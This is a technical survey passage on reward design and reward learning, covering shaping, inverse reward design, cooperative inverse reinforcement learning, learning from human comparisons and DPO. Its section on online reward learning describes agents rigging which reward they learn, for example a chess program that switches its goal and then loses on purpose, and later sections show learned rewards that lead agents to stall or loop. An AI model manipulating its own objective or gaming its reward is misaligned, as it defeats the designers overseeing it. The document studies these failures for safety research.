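R(s, a) = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s. The second term is 0 for an action the bird took there one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago, so a positive β₂ encourages the bird to search systematically. For each planning depth, the researchers simulated birds with many pairs of weights and kept the pair that led to the most worms.

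At depth 0 the bird does not plan, so no reward helps. At depth 8 it can always see a route to the worm, and the objective reward is already as good as any. At the depths in between, the extra term helped a great deal. In some cases a bird with the best weights matched or outperformed one that used the objective reward and planned two steps deeper.

In the second experiment, the bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees the worm only when standing on it. It also treats what it sees as the complete state, so it cannot keep track of which corridors it has already searched. The table gives averages over 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

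| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random moves | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent that remembers its search | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the objective reward, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because it learned to expect a worm where it had found its first one and kept returning there, although the next worm always appeared somewhere else. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for actions not taken recently. With these weights, the bird still didn't know where the worm was, but it kept moving from corridor to corridor and found most of the worms that a bird with a good memory would have found.

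Another experiment put a dark room in the middle of the grid, where the bird could not tell two squares apart. With the objective reward, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, and ate 0.0138 worms per step. With a reward that penalised situations its model predicted badly, it walked round the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best policy that avoids the room. Rounded versions of that reward's weights also worked well in a world with a strong wind instead of the dark room. This is some evidence that designers could reuse such rewards, although the two worlds were very similar.

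### Why shaping would not have helped the bird

The gain disappears for an unbounded agent because it already finds the policy that maximises the objective return, and a different reward can at best lead it to the same policy. Improving the agent therefore reduces the benefit of a special reward and may make that reward harmful. The lawn penalty of 12 helped a robot that saw four steps ahead. If roadworks lengthen the pavement route to 8 steps, the same penalty will make a robot that sees the whole route take the pavement for an objective return of 2, when crossing the lawn would give 4.

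Potential-based shaping avoids this danger because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It would have been the better remedy for the short-sighted delivery robot, if the designer knew roughly how good each state was. But it would not have helped the bird that could not see the worm. That bird planned without limit in a mistaken model of the world. The shaping theorem holds for any transition probabilities, including those in the bird's model, so a potential based on what the bird could see would not have changed its plan. The reward that worked changed which policy was optimal in that model.

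Sorg and colleagues add that most research on shaping tries to make an agent settle on the right behaviour sooner, but the bird has to keep exploring forever because the worm's location changes after each meal.

### Paying for the search

The results for the birds leave out the computing time needed to find the weights, which a designer could have spent on deeper planning. Bratman and colleagues use "weak mitigation" for cases where a better reward exists, and "strong mitigation" for cases where the designer still gains after counting the time spent searching for it. To test for strong mitigation, they built agents in which one part plans and another adjusts the planner's reward, and compared them with ordinary agents that had the same processor time for each decision.

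In a foraging task like the bird's, the divided agent did better when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, deeper planning worked better. In Othello, adjusting the reward nearly doubled the time per decision for one setting of the planner, but for the same total time the divided agent still played better against a fixed opponent. Its reward weighted each piece by its square, and it learned these weights over 30,000 games. In a taxi task where the planner was also learning how the world worked, one version of the reward-adjusting part did poorly, perhaps because the planner it guided kept changing.

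The method for adjusting the Othello rewards comes from Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. It relies on a planner to turn the reward into behaviour, so the reward's weights θ are indirectly the parameters of a policy. Changing θ changes the policy, which changes the designer's average return U(θ).

For the first stage, the agent plans d steps ahead with its current reward, computes a value Q(a; θ) for each action, and picks an action by Boltzmann choice. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the effect of each weight on Q(a; θ) is the discounted total of that feature along the planned course, which the agent can add up as it plans. This gives the gradient of the probability μ(a) of the action it took. The second stage uses a standard method for improving policies. After each step the agent computes

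z ← βz + ∇μ(a) / μ(a)

θ ← θ + α(r z − λθ)

Here r is the objective reward the agent has just received and α is a learning rate. The vector z is a fading record of the changes in θ that would have made recent actions more likely. If a worm turns up, θ moves in the direction of z. The small term λθ keeps the weights from growing without limit.

Sorg and colleagues proved that the weights settle at a stable point, typically close to a local optimum of U. The proof assumes that the agent has a fixed model and that its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it started. In the foraging task, at every planning depth too short to reach the worm, birds that adjusted their rewards did better than birds that kept theirs fixed.

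They also gave the bird a wrong model in which the walls did not exist. With a separate reward for every combination of observation and action, it still reached the best possible return, though it needed more than ten times as long. This is possible because the Bellman equation also works backwards. For any values C(o, a) that would lead to good behaviour, and any model T, the reward

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) maxₐ′ C(o′, a′)

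makes C the solution. Such a reward corrects the errors of one particular model, and nobody could read the designer's goal from it.

### The written reward as evidence

In the work described so far, the designer knows her goal exactly and the agent is limited. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who makes mistakes. She writes a proxy reward, which may misstate the objective reward it stands in for. She has usually tested the proxy in a few environments, so it probably leads to good behaviour there. The agent should treat the proxy as evidence of what she wants, and take into account where she tested it.

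Let w be the weights of the objective reward, v the weights she wrote, and M the environment she wrote them for. Let φ_v be the feature totals that a robot collects on average in M if it plans with v. The probability that she writes v is

P(v | w, M) = exp(β w · φ_v) / Z(w)

The product w · φ_v is the objective return of the behaviour that v produces, and β measures how good the designer is at designing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ_v′) over all the rewards v′ she could have written. Given a prior over w, Bayes' theorem gives a distribution over the objective reward.

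This formula depends on the written weights only through the behaviour they produce in M. Suppose a very reliable designer writes c = 3 for the original delivery map, and the robot starts by treating c as uniformly distributed between 0 and 6. Any number above 2 would have sent the robot round the lawn, so it concludes only that c lies between 2 and 6. When roadworks lengthen the pavement route to 8 steps, a robot that took the 3 literally would cross the lawn, and so would one that maximised its expected return over this range. But a robot that plans for the worst case would go round, because if c is 6, crossing returns only 1, against 2 for going round.

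If the designer had learned from the lawn's owner that c was 3, this caution makes the robot discard a correct number.

The method makes more sense for things that the designer never considered. In the main experiment, the designer writes a reward for a grid of dirt, grass and a target, intending the robot to reach the target quickly and keep off the grass. The robot then has to work in a grid that is also 5% lava. The first grid had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the robot can infer nothing about that weight. A robot that takes the written reward literally walks through the lava if that is shorter, while one that plans for the worst case walks around it because lava may be very bad.

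In a harder version, the robot had only 50 numbers describing each square and no lava detector. The designer's reward came from a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of each familiar terrain, and its value for lava was arbitrary. The robot that used inverse reward design still entered lava much less often than the one that took the designer's reward literally. When the reward instead used the output of a terrain classifier, all the methods did worse, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

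Calculating Z(w) requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so the researchers approximated it. In one approximation, they computed what the robot would do in M with the written reward, treated this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and applied maximum-entropy inference. The method also assumes a linear reward, so it cannot infer an objective that no set of weights expresses.

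Another difficulty with worst-case planning is that it needs a common zero point to compare returns under different rewards. If the robot measures all features relative to one action, that action scores 0 under every reward, and the robot chooses it unless another action is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points and found that the average features from the first grid worked best, but they expect the right choice to vary between tasks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold, so they suggest that it should ask the designer about new things, which their robot could not do.

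### Several rewards from one designer

If a written reward is evidence, a designer can supply more by writing several. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets her write a separate reward for each test environment, without checking that it works in the others. The program then multiplies the likelihoods of these rewards. For example, a reward that sends the delivery robot round the lawn on the original map implies that c is at least 2. If her reward for the map with roadworks makes the robot cross the lawn, c is at most 5. Together, the two rewards narrow c to between 2 and 5, even if they contain quite different numbers.

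In studies with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm, people took 51.4% less time on average when they wrote a separate reward for each environment than when they wrote one reward for all of them. The separate rewards also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. When every environment contained all of them, writing separate rewards was no easier. The researchers showed participants the path that the robot should take, so the studies measured how well people can turn a known goal into numbers, but not how well they can decide what they want.

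*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) lets the program choose what to ask the designer. In the paper's example, Alice is training a program to buy plane tickets. She dislikes stopovers and, to a lesser extent, overnight flights. She stops adjusting the reward once the program picks her favourite flight from her test list, but that choice does not reveal her dislike of overnight flights. So the program offers her two rewards that lead to flights she would not normally choose, an overnight flight for $6 and a daytime flight for $8. If she picks the reward that leads to the $8 flight, she must be willing to pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight.

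The program asks the designer to compare the small set of rewards that it expects to reveal most about her objective reward. It scores each set by the uncertainty in her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if her reward were known, so it avoids questions she would answer at random. Unlike the value of information, this score includes information about the reward that would not change any decision.

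In simulations, after about five questions, randomly chosen small sets led to better behaviour in new environments than a single choice from the full range of rewards. Carefully chosen sets did even better and often recovered the objective reward completely. But the simulated people answered exactly as the program's model assumed, and the researchers had not yet tested the method with real people. The method also doesn't solve the lava problem. If the training environment contains no lava, how a reward treats lava makes no difference to behaviour there, so the designer's choices between rewards can't show how they value it.

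### A robot that stays uncertain

These methods learn about the objective reward before the robot starts work. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed a model in which the robot learns about it while working. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior distribution over θ and updates it by watching what the person does.

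In the cooperative game, the robot's aim is always to increase the person's reward, not to adopt it as its own. If she heads for the kitchen every morning to get coffee, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could produce a robot that tries to get coffee for itself, while the robot in the cooperative game learns to bring her the coffee. Both players benefit when the robot knows θ, which gives the person a reason to teach it and the robot a reason to ask.

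A small example shows why a good teacher may not act like an expert. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She can make two items, in any combination. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. It starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ was below 0.5, act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), while an expert who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is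 exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task. An expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teacher who took the robot's learning into account visited the other good places too. Across 500 random rewards, the robot that had watched the teacher did better, whether the reward had 3 features or 10. People who are used to training robots will therefore probably violate a designer's assumption that demonstrations are optimal, because they are trying to be helpful.

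They also proved that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, and that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games between two players with different information, but still hard. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the person has full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Their version also works with people who are not perfectly rational.

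The person's policy in this game is harder to set than the robot's. The optimal solution assumes that the two players have agreed on their policies in advance, but nobody can program the person. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that she would have to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, so in complicated experiments she may find it easier just to demonstrate the task well.

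### Steering what one learns

A robot that learns its reward while acting on it might affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The first answer the child gets will determine what counts as success. Succeeding as a banker is easy and yields a reward of 10, while succeeding as a doctor is hard and yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask.

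In general, a learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward R after a complete history h. An agent that maximises the reward it will end up with gives a policy π the value

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

The policy influences this value by affecting both how well the agent scores on each reward and which reward will count. An agent may therefore take an action that lowers its score on every reward it might adopt. If asking the mother lowered both rewards by 1, the child would still ask her, for a total of 9 instead of 1.

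Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that limit such behaviour. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child cannot push the result towards banking, so the process is unriggable. Even an unriggable process is not entirely safe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program should win for its own side. Before the toss, it can arrange for its reward to favour the other side. The chance of a reward for a white win is ½ either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing is easier than winning, so the program makes the switch and then loses on purpose.

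The stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment μ, and the agent merely learns those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

If the parents always agree, for instance, asking either one reveals something that was already true. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

They demonstrated the faults with Q-learning in a small grid, where the agent could collect money or a stethoscope and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. They counted the mother's answer as correct. When she was certain to say "banker", the agent still went to ask her before collecting the money, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it avoided them. Until it asked, its reward was an even mixture of the banker and doctor rewards, so it took the money for an apparent 4.9. By the correct reward,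 it scored −0.1 instead of a possible 0.9.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning meets the stronger condition in theory. The parameter θ is fixed before the game starts, and the robot updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' theorem, so nothing the robot does can change what the person wants. The danger returns if the robot has a bad model of the person. Suppose the lawn's owner says that c is 1 when the grass is brown and 6 when it is green, and the robot adopts her latest answer. It does best to ask in a drought, because it can then cross for a return of 6. A robot that knew how the season affects her answers could predict them, so it would learn nothing about c by asking and would have no reason to time the question this way.

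Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour has an incentive to write the note itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that person would have written had the agent never been switched on, a forged note gives it no information about that reward. In the grid, an agent built this way treated the right career as whatever the mother would have said if asked, and it showed none of the faults.

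The remedy requires the agent to work out what would have happened, and someone must define terms such as "asking" and "mother" precisely enough for a machine. It also conflicts with a common reason for learning rewards online, that people can correct the agent when they see it going wrong. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable. They leave open whether a designer could settle for a process that is nearly unriggable and still easy to correct.

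## Learning rewards from human comparisons since 2017

A reward function for a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot is hard to write, and people cannot demonstrate the movement because their bodies have a different shape. But most people can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such comparisons to train neural networks. Their program learns a reward function from the comparisons and trains an agent on it while people keep comparing clips.

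### From answers to a reward model

Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and improves its policy under the current reward model, a neural network r̂ that assigns a reward to each observation and action. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks the better one, calls them equally good or declines to compare them. Training adjusts the network to fit all the answers collected so far.

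Let R̂₁ and R̂₂ be the sums of r̂ over the two clips. The program assumes that the person follows Boltzmann choice:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R̂₁) / [exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(R̂₂ − R̂₁))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums, much as chess ratings predict the winner from the difference between the two players' ratings.

The loss for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If R̂₁ exceeds R̂₂ by 1, the model gives a probability of 0.73 that the person will choose clip 1. The loss is 0.31 if they choose clip 1 and 1.31 if they choose clip 2. Training shifts the difference R̂₁ − R̂₂ in favour of the chosen clip, in proportion to the probability the model gave the other clip, so an unlikely answer has more effect than a likely one. The calculation also includes a one-in-ten chance that an answer is random, because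 people sometimes slip even when one clip is clearly better.

Christiano and colleagues first tried tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used to score its performance. On eight simulated robot tasks, about 700 answers were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave positive values to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

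Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers for each. In the racing game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the game's own score by a comparable method, because the judges favoured any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

The backflip took 900 answers and less than an hour of a person's time. Another agent learned from about 1,300 answers to drive level with the other cars in Enduro, which the game's score does not reward. For the Atari games, 5,000 answers took roughly five hours. That labour would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. At those prices, there was little reason to reduce the number of questions further.

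The timing of the questions mattered more. When all the questions came at the start of training, the reward model had no data on the situations that the agent reached later. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same rally over and over.

### Training language models

For language models, the clips people compare are usually single answers to a question. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, trace this use from a 2019 summarising model to ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The language model writes an answer one token at a time and typically gets no reward from the reward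 model until the last token.

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Let π₀(y | x) be the original probability of answer y to question x, and π(y | x) the new one. If training maximises the reward r minus β ln(π/π₀), on average, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this equation for the reward:

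r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Two answers to the same question share the same Z(x), so it cancels when the logistic formula takes the difference between their rewards. The developer can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the formula and train the model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. At β = 0.1, a 90% predicted preference for one answer means that training has multiplied the odds between the two answers by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Modest changes to the probabilities of individual tokens can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

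This makes training simpler but keeps the same assumption about how people choose. In its basic form, the method also uses a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody judges the new answers that the model learns to write. The Pong agent is a reason to worry about this, though a language model that starts from sensible text is less likely to go wrong than an agent that starts from random moves.

### What the interview of 2000 had

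Training from comparisons usually lacks three features of the prenatal program by Chajewska and her co-authors. That program asked one woman about her own utilities, chose questions by their value of information, and stopped when the expected loss from its recommendation was small enough.

Learning from human comparisons pools many judges' answers into a single reward model. Suppose two lawn owners, one with c = 1 and the other with c = 6, each answer half of a large set of questions about which of the delivery robot's two routes is better. Under Boltzmann choice, the first prefers the long way round 27% of the time and the second 98%, so the pooled share is about 63%. The reward model fits this with c ≈ 2.5, which is neither owner's value nor their average. The robot then goes round both lawns, and the first owner loses 1 unit of reward on every delivery. Christiano and colleagues mention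 inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason why human answers were often less useful than a program's.

Their program also chooses questions more crudely. It trains three reward models on different samples of the answers, draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, and shows people the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. The predictions may differ over something that doesn't affect the best policy, and on some tasks this rule did worse than picking pairs at random. The researchers wrote that the ideal would be to choose questions by their value of information, but they left that to later work.

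The program stops when it has used up a budget set in advance, regardless of the answers. A fixed budget is easier to defend for a reward model than for a clinic, because the prenatal program had one decision to recommend, while a reward model has to guide an agent through thousands of situations that change as the agent learns.

### Demonstrations and comparisons as choices

By 2020, researchers had separate methods for learning from demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and several other kinds of behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, noticed that nearly all of them fit one formula. The person chooses an option c* from a set C, and a function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, whose total reward is r(ψ(c)). Then

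P(c* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over all the options in C, and β measures how reliably she picks the better ones. The kinds of evidence differ in the set and the translation.

| Evidence | What the person chose from | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips on the screen | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Everything she could have demonstrated | The behaviour itself |
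| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot's arm | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching off | Switching the robot off or leaving it alone | Stopping there, or finishing the plan |
| Written reward | Every reward she could have written | What the robot does in training with that reward |

Even the state of a robot's surroundings can be evidence of what people want. If a carpet or lawn between the robot and its goal has no footprints, people have probably been walking around it, and the robot should too.

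When a courier has only two routes, watching which one she takes is mathematically equivalent to asking which one she prefers. If a courier at the depot gets a return of 5 for going round the lawn and 7 − c for crossing it, she goes round with probability 1 / (1 + exp(β(2 − c))). If a program instead shows her clips of the two complete trips and asks which she prefers, she chooses the trip round the lawn with the same probability, because the options and their returns are the same. Nine trips round the lawn and one across it therefore give the same estimate of c as nine answers in favour of going round and one against. At β = 1, that estimate is c ≈ 4.2.

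A demonstration and a comparison provide different information when there are more than two options. If the courier could also go through the yard, a trip round the lawn is evidence that the courier prefers this route to both of the others, while a comparison concerns only the two routes on the screen. The questioner can also make up options that the courier never meets. Comparing a clip of an eight-step walk on the pavement with a clip of the lawn crossing tests whether c exceeds 5, which ordinary deliveries would not test so directly, however many there were. The reliability β may also differ, since a courier in a hurry may choose less carefully than the same person at a screen.

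Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a program will get a person's set of options wrong when it can't observe that set. For example, a courier who has never noticed a short cut has only one option, so a program that includes both routes in her set will wrongly infer from every trip that she prefers the longer one.

Every kind of evidence gives a likelihood for the same reward, so a program can multiply the likelihoods if the choices are independent given the reward. It can also compare the expected information from each kind. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best evidence to request when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine adjustments.

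### Robots that watch first and ask later

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, proposed a method that follows this order. The robot uses one or more demonstrations to form an initial distribution over the reward weights, then refines it by asking the person to compare trajectories. They proved that, for the questions their method selects, starting with the demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with the questions. The demonstrations are equally informative in either order, but seeing them first helps the robot choose better questions.

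In simulation, one demonstration followed by 10 questions gave the same accuracy as 30 questions alone on a driving task, 35 on a lunar lander and 20 on a robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help. On the robot arm, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, probably because good demonstrations of that task are hard to give.

Bıyık and colleagues' method also accounts for whether a person can answer a question. It scores each question by subtracting the person's own uncertainty from the robot's uncertainty about her answer, much as *Active Inverse Reward Design* does. This avoids asking someone whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. An earlier rule looked for questions to which every answer was equally likely, so two identical clips would score perfectly. In studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm, participants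 found the questions chosen by the newer method easier.

Another 15 people trained the real arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions, which the robot chose by the earlier rule. They judged that the robot did the task better when trained with questions, and they preferred training it that way. They did not find it easier, partly because the robot needed about 45 seconds to prepare each question. When trained only with demonstrations, the robot often made no attempt to reach the goal, because it had learned to put avoiding the obstacle ahead of almost everything else.

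Finally, Bıyık and colleagues gave each question a cost and proved that the robot should stop when no question's expected information exceeds its cost. This brings back a stopping rule, but the rule measures information about the reward rather than improvement in the decision. Suppose the robot knows that c lies between 2 and 6. Asking a reliable owner whether c exceeds 4 yields a full bit of information, the most a yes-or-no question can give. But the robot will go round the lawn whatever the answer, so the program of 2000 would already have stopped asking.

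### What people judge in a clip

All the reward models above assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Suppose the delivery robot is on the pavement, three steps from the door. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps back to the depot. Each step has a reward of −1, so both clips add up to −2. The model therefore predicts that people will choose between them at random, but almost everyone would prefer the first.

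Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge clips by regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done. If nothing is random, the regret of a clip that starts in state s₀ and ends in s_T is

regret = V*(s₀) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(s_T)]

The value is 7 at three steps from the door and 9 at one step, so the first clip has a regret of 7 − (−2 + 9) = 0. The depot's value is 5 when c = 3, so the second clip has a regret of 7 − (−2 + 5) = 4. Boltzmann choice over regret predicts that people pick the first clip 98% of the time. When outcomes are random, the general version of regret adds up how much worse each action is than the best one available, so a bad bet still adds regret even if it happens to win.

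To test this, the researchers had people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk play a game in which a van delivers to a destination on a 10 by 10 grid. The players learned the rewards as sums of money, such as $50 for arriving and −$50 for hitting a sheep, and then compared pairs of clips. Excluding people who had not understood the task left 1,812 answers from 50 participants. The average loss in predicting new answers was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which means that they gave the actual answers a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

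The difference was larger in the behaviour the rewards produced. When Knox and colleagues trained on small batches of these answers, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With large batches, both models led to nearly optimal driving. But the researchers had added a second round of clip pairs solely to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than random driving without them.

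The regret model assumes that judges can recognise a good move. These participants had been taught the game and its rewards, but a person comparing two long legal arguments may not know which would win. The model is also hard to compute, because V* changes whenever the reward model does. The researchers approximated V* from a library of ready-made policies, which is easy on a grid but much harder for a language model.

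### Why the wrong model often works

Knox and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why training on the assumption that people judge clips by summed reward has worked so well, even if the assumption is false. If people instead choose by regret, a program that fits a sum of rewards to their answers learns the advantages of the actions, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). These equal the average reward an agent receives when a designer shapes the true reward with V*, the ideal potential in the 1999 work on shaping, so using them as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

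The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Developers have often trained them as if each answer were a separate task, even though a conversation has many turns. Training this way on a true reward would make a model ignore how its answer affects later turns. An advantage already includes those effects, so picking the answer with the highest advantage is the right policy.

The program only estimates the advantages, though, and when all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step doesn't change its predictions. If the constant makes the estimates around some loop add up to more than zero, an agent that treats them as rewards circles for ever, like the delivery robot with an extra 2 for each step. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent hurries to finish even where it should carry on. In 1,080 simulated runs, the researchers compared this kind of agent with one that took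 the action with the highest estimate. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better. Adding clips that continue after the end of the task, with a reward of zero for each further step, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Choices based on expectations

The regret model also assumes that people know how the world works. *Choice between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) suggested a model in which they can be wrong about this. In this model, a person scores a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of its rewards plus V(s_T), the further reward she expects from its last state.

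The three models can rank two clips differently when the clips start in different places. In the first clip, the delivery robot starts two steps from the door and takes a step back. In the second, it takes a step forward from the depot. The table gives each clip's score for c = 3 and a judge with correct expectations.

| Model | Step back near the door | Step forward from the depot |
|---|---|---|
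| Summed reward | −1 | −1 |
| Minus regret | −2 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 6 | 5 |

Someone who compares the clips by regret prefers the second, because the robot made a better move, while someone who compares them by bootstrapped return prefers the first, because the parcel ends up closer to the door. People can probably judge either way, depending on the wording of the question.

A program using this model learns r and V as separate functions and trains the agent only on r, much as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning sets aside a potential. Marklund and Van Roy tested it on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 by 5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one. Their answers differed, but the program recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons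 of short clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the person's expectations then cancelled out. The method has not yet been shown to work with real people, whose beliefs need not fit any single function V.

### Means mistaken for ends

If people choose by bootstrapped return and the program fits summed reward, their expectations can end up in the learned reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly this can turn out in a task with three states. In a version with the delivery robot, the robot waits at the depot for parcels, with a reward of 0 per step. If it accepts work, a parcel arrives with probability ε at each step and the robot goes to the garden gate, where the reward is −1. It can stay at the gate indefinitely, at −1 per step,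 or go on to the door, where the reward is M, after which it returns to the depot. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

Let ε = 1/15 and M = 20. In an average cycle, a robot that always moves on spends 15 steps at the depot, one at the gate and one at the door. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in these 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy is to stand at the gate forever, which earns an average of −1 per step.

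The gate is still valuable because the door comes next. If the depot has a value of 0, the formulas of Marklund and colleagues give the gate a value of about 16.76 and the door 18.88. A robot that receives these values as rewards can earn 16.76 per step by standing at the gate. Delivering parcels earns an average of only (16.76 + 18.88)/17 ≈ 2.10 per step, because the robot has to wait so long at the depot. The robot therefore stands at the gate, and no policy is worse by the designer's standard.

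A small admixture of value is enough. Suppose the robot's reward is (1 − w) times the true reward plus w times the value. The gate then has a reward of −1 + 17.76w and the door 20 − 1.12w. Standing at the gate is better than delivering when

−1 + 17.76w > (20 − 1.12w)/16

which is true once w exceeds about 0.13. If a parcel arrives only once in 1,000 steps and a delivery is worth 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.002. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the robot ends up with the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

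Learning from comparisons can produce the value function instead of the reward. Suppose each clip shows a single step, both clips in a pair start in the same state, and the reward model scores states alone. The starting state adds the same amount to both clips, so the person's preference depends only on the values of the two end states. The program's model has no term for the value V, so it fits the whole difference as reward. With enough answers, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and value.

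Potential-based shaping uses the same values but avoids this fault because it rewards the robot for changes in value, not for being somewhere valuable. With V* as the potential and no discounting, moving from the gate to the door gives a reward of −1 + (18.88 − 16.76) ≈ 1.12. Standing at the gate doesn't change the potential, so the reward is still −1. The shaping rewards add up to zero over a full cycle, and delivering remains the best policy.

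This also explains how the same kind of answer can lead to the harmless result of Knox and colleagues or to the harmful one here. At the gate, people prefer the step to the door over standing still by 18.88 − 16.76 = 2.12. A reward model that scores steps can give 0 to moving on and −2.12 to standing still, which are the advantages of those actions. A model that scores only the state where the robot ends up has to give the door 2.12 more than the gate, and comparisons elsewhere then force it to give the gate far more than the depot. Letting the reward depend on the action as well as the state therefore makes the safer solution possible, but the answers don't guarantee that training will find it.

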